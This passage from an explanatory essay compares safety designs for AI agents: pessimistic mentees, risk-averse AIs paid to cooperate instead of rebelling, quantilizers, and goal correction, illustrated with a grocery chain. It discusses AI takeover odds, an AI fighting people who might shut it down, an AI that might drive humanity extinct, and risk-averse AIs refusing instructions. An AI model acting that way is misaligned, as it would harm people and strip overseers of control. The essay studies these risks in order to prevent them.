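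The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, which makes this approach the most direct answer to changes nobody considered. It also doesn't require a correct proxy, provided the mentor wouldn't cause the event either. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help by making the true world, and therefore its twin, more probable.

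A change in the environment makes such an agent more cautious. A grocery agent may have precedents for selling nearly expired food but none for doing so after the rival has closed, so a sufficiently pessimistic one would leave that decision to its mentor. It might do the same with ordinary orders, since those are also unprecedented in the new conditions. Pessimism limits harm well, but the agent's robustness after a change depends on having a competent mentor available.

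The theorem assumes that the true world is one of the agent's models, and the general version requires far too much computation to run. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Still, their agent maximizes its worst-case value and can outperform its mentor, so it isn't a satisficer.

### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

The proposal in Forethought's essay on risk-averse AIs is also a form of maximizing. Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AIs to approximate the utility function

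$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets its aversion to risk. Utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI gets. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01, a successful rebellion brings unlimited wealth, and a failed one brings nothing. The table shows the smallest payment, in whole dollars, that makes cooperation more attractive.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay as promised | Payment needed |
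| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 80% | 90% | $220 |
| 95% | 90% | No payment is enough |

At a 10% discount rate, $394 is worth about 10 cents a day, so people could afford to pay far more than the minimum. The AI's attitude to risk also stays the same as it gets richer or poorer, which is useful in a changing world.

More risk aversion isn't always safer. An AI with $\alpha = 0.01$ would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but a more risk-averse AI with $\alpha = 1$ would steal. A risk-averse AI may also refuse instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. If it cared only about human welfare, it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.

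Some readers worried that risk-averse AIs would deprive people of warning shots, because they would rebel only when nearly certain to win. One reply, in a discussion of Forethought's essay, was that relying on failed rebellions as warnings means accepting a real chance that one succeeds. An AI that accepted payment to reveal its misalignment could provide similar evidence without the damage.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training on a written description of the desired character can make models with 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in unfamiliar settings. It leaves open whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for people to buy their cooperation. A takeover would involve far higher stakes than any gamble in training. In a forum reply about the Forethought essay, one of its authors was unsure whether risk aversion in superintelligent AIs would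 extend to such stakes.

A more basic problem with quantilizers is how to train them. One of the essay's authors called this an open problem in a reply on Forethought's newsletter. Neither Carey's networks nor best-of-$n$ sampling guarantees that a highly capable agent will keep drawing from the intended base distribution. Risk aversion is easier to reward accurately, since a trainer can calculate which of two gambles the AI should choose.

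### Correcting the goal during use

None of these designs corrects a wrong proxy. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues assume that designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, but the researchers suggest updating it afterward. Designers could give feedback as they watch the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. The researchers hope this approach would avoid the loss of usefulness that comes with limiting the agent's capabilities. They leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

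Suppose the owners take four weeks after the rival closes to notice the stale food and correct the score. Until then, as before, stale food makes up all of a maximizer's sales but at most 20% of a 0.1-quantilizer's.

| | Goal never corrected | Goal corrected after four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizer | Full harm every week | Four weeks of full harm |
| 0.1-quantilizer | At most a fifth of full harm every week | At most 0.8 weeks of full harm |

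A maximizer with a corrected goal does less harm than an uncorrected quantilizer if the quantilizer causes its maximum harm for more than 20 weeks. Using a quantilizer and correcting its goal works best, because the quantilizer limits the damage while people find the error. If a single bad sale could kill someone, correction after four weeks would come too late, so limiting the agent's actions beforehand would matter more.

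### Two changes at the grocery chain

The next table compares the designs on the harm claim, using the stale food, and on the robustness claim, using the slower deliveries.

| Agent | Stale food becomes profitable | Deliveries slow from two days to two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizer that expected both changes | Sells it immediately | Orders earlier immediately |
| Mentee | Sells it once it predicts the profit | Adapts, with some help from its mentor |
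| Pessimistic agent | Leaves the decision to its mentor | Asks for help often, then adapts |
| Risk-averse AI | Sells it if its job rewards that | Adapts |
| Maximizer with a continually corrected goal | Sells it until people object | Adapts |
| 0.1-quantilizer with an old base | Sells it at most 20% of the time | Keeps ordering too late |

The optimizers generally adapt better to the slower deliveries, but only the pessimistic agent and the quantilizer limit the harm from stale food without waiting for someone to correct the score. Risk aversion addresses a different harm, the temptation to rebel. An optimizer that expects change can therefore match or beat a satisficer on robustness, but expecting change isn't enough to make it safe.

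### Using the slack

Heitzig's group agrees that mildness alone isn't enough, though it thinks modest targets may be necessary for safety. The group wants to use explicit safety criteria to choose among acceptable policies. It sees two problems with picking one at random: comparing complete policies may take too much computation in a task with many steps, and unsafe policies may not be rare enough for a random choice to be safe.

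One critic replied that the real problem is conflicting goals, because an AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still fight people who might shut it down. The group agreed that this is a serious problem and answered that a safe system should reject such a task, perhaps after a human jury has reviewed its plan.

An optimizer can also account for safety by subtracting a penalty for side effects from each plan's score. In a fixed environment, a suitable penalty can often lead to the same choice as a threshold, but the two can lead to different choices when conditions change. Suppose careless plan A has 50 units of side effects and careful plan B has 10. The satisficer takes the plan with the fewest side effects among those that score at least 75, or the highest-scoring plan if none does. The optimizer subtracts 0.6 points for each unit of side effects.

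| Conditions | Score of A | Score of B | Satisficer | Optimizer with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 100 | 80 | B | B (74 against 70) |
| Boom | 200 | 160 | B | A (170 against 154) |
| Slump | 50 | 40 | A | B (34 against 20) |

In a boom, the optimizer accepts more side effects because there is more to gain, while the satisficer already has enough. In a slump, the satisficer gives up safety to get as close as it can to its target. The satisficer would avoid this by asking for help when no plan reaches 75, and a fixed limit on side effects would prevent the optimizer's mistake.
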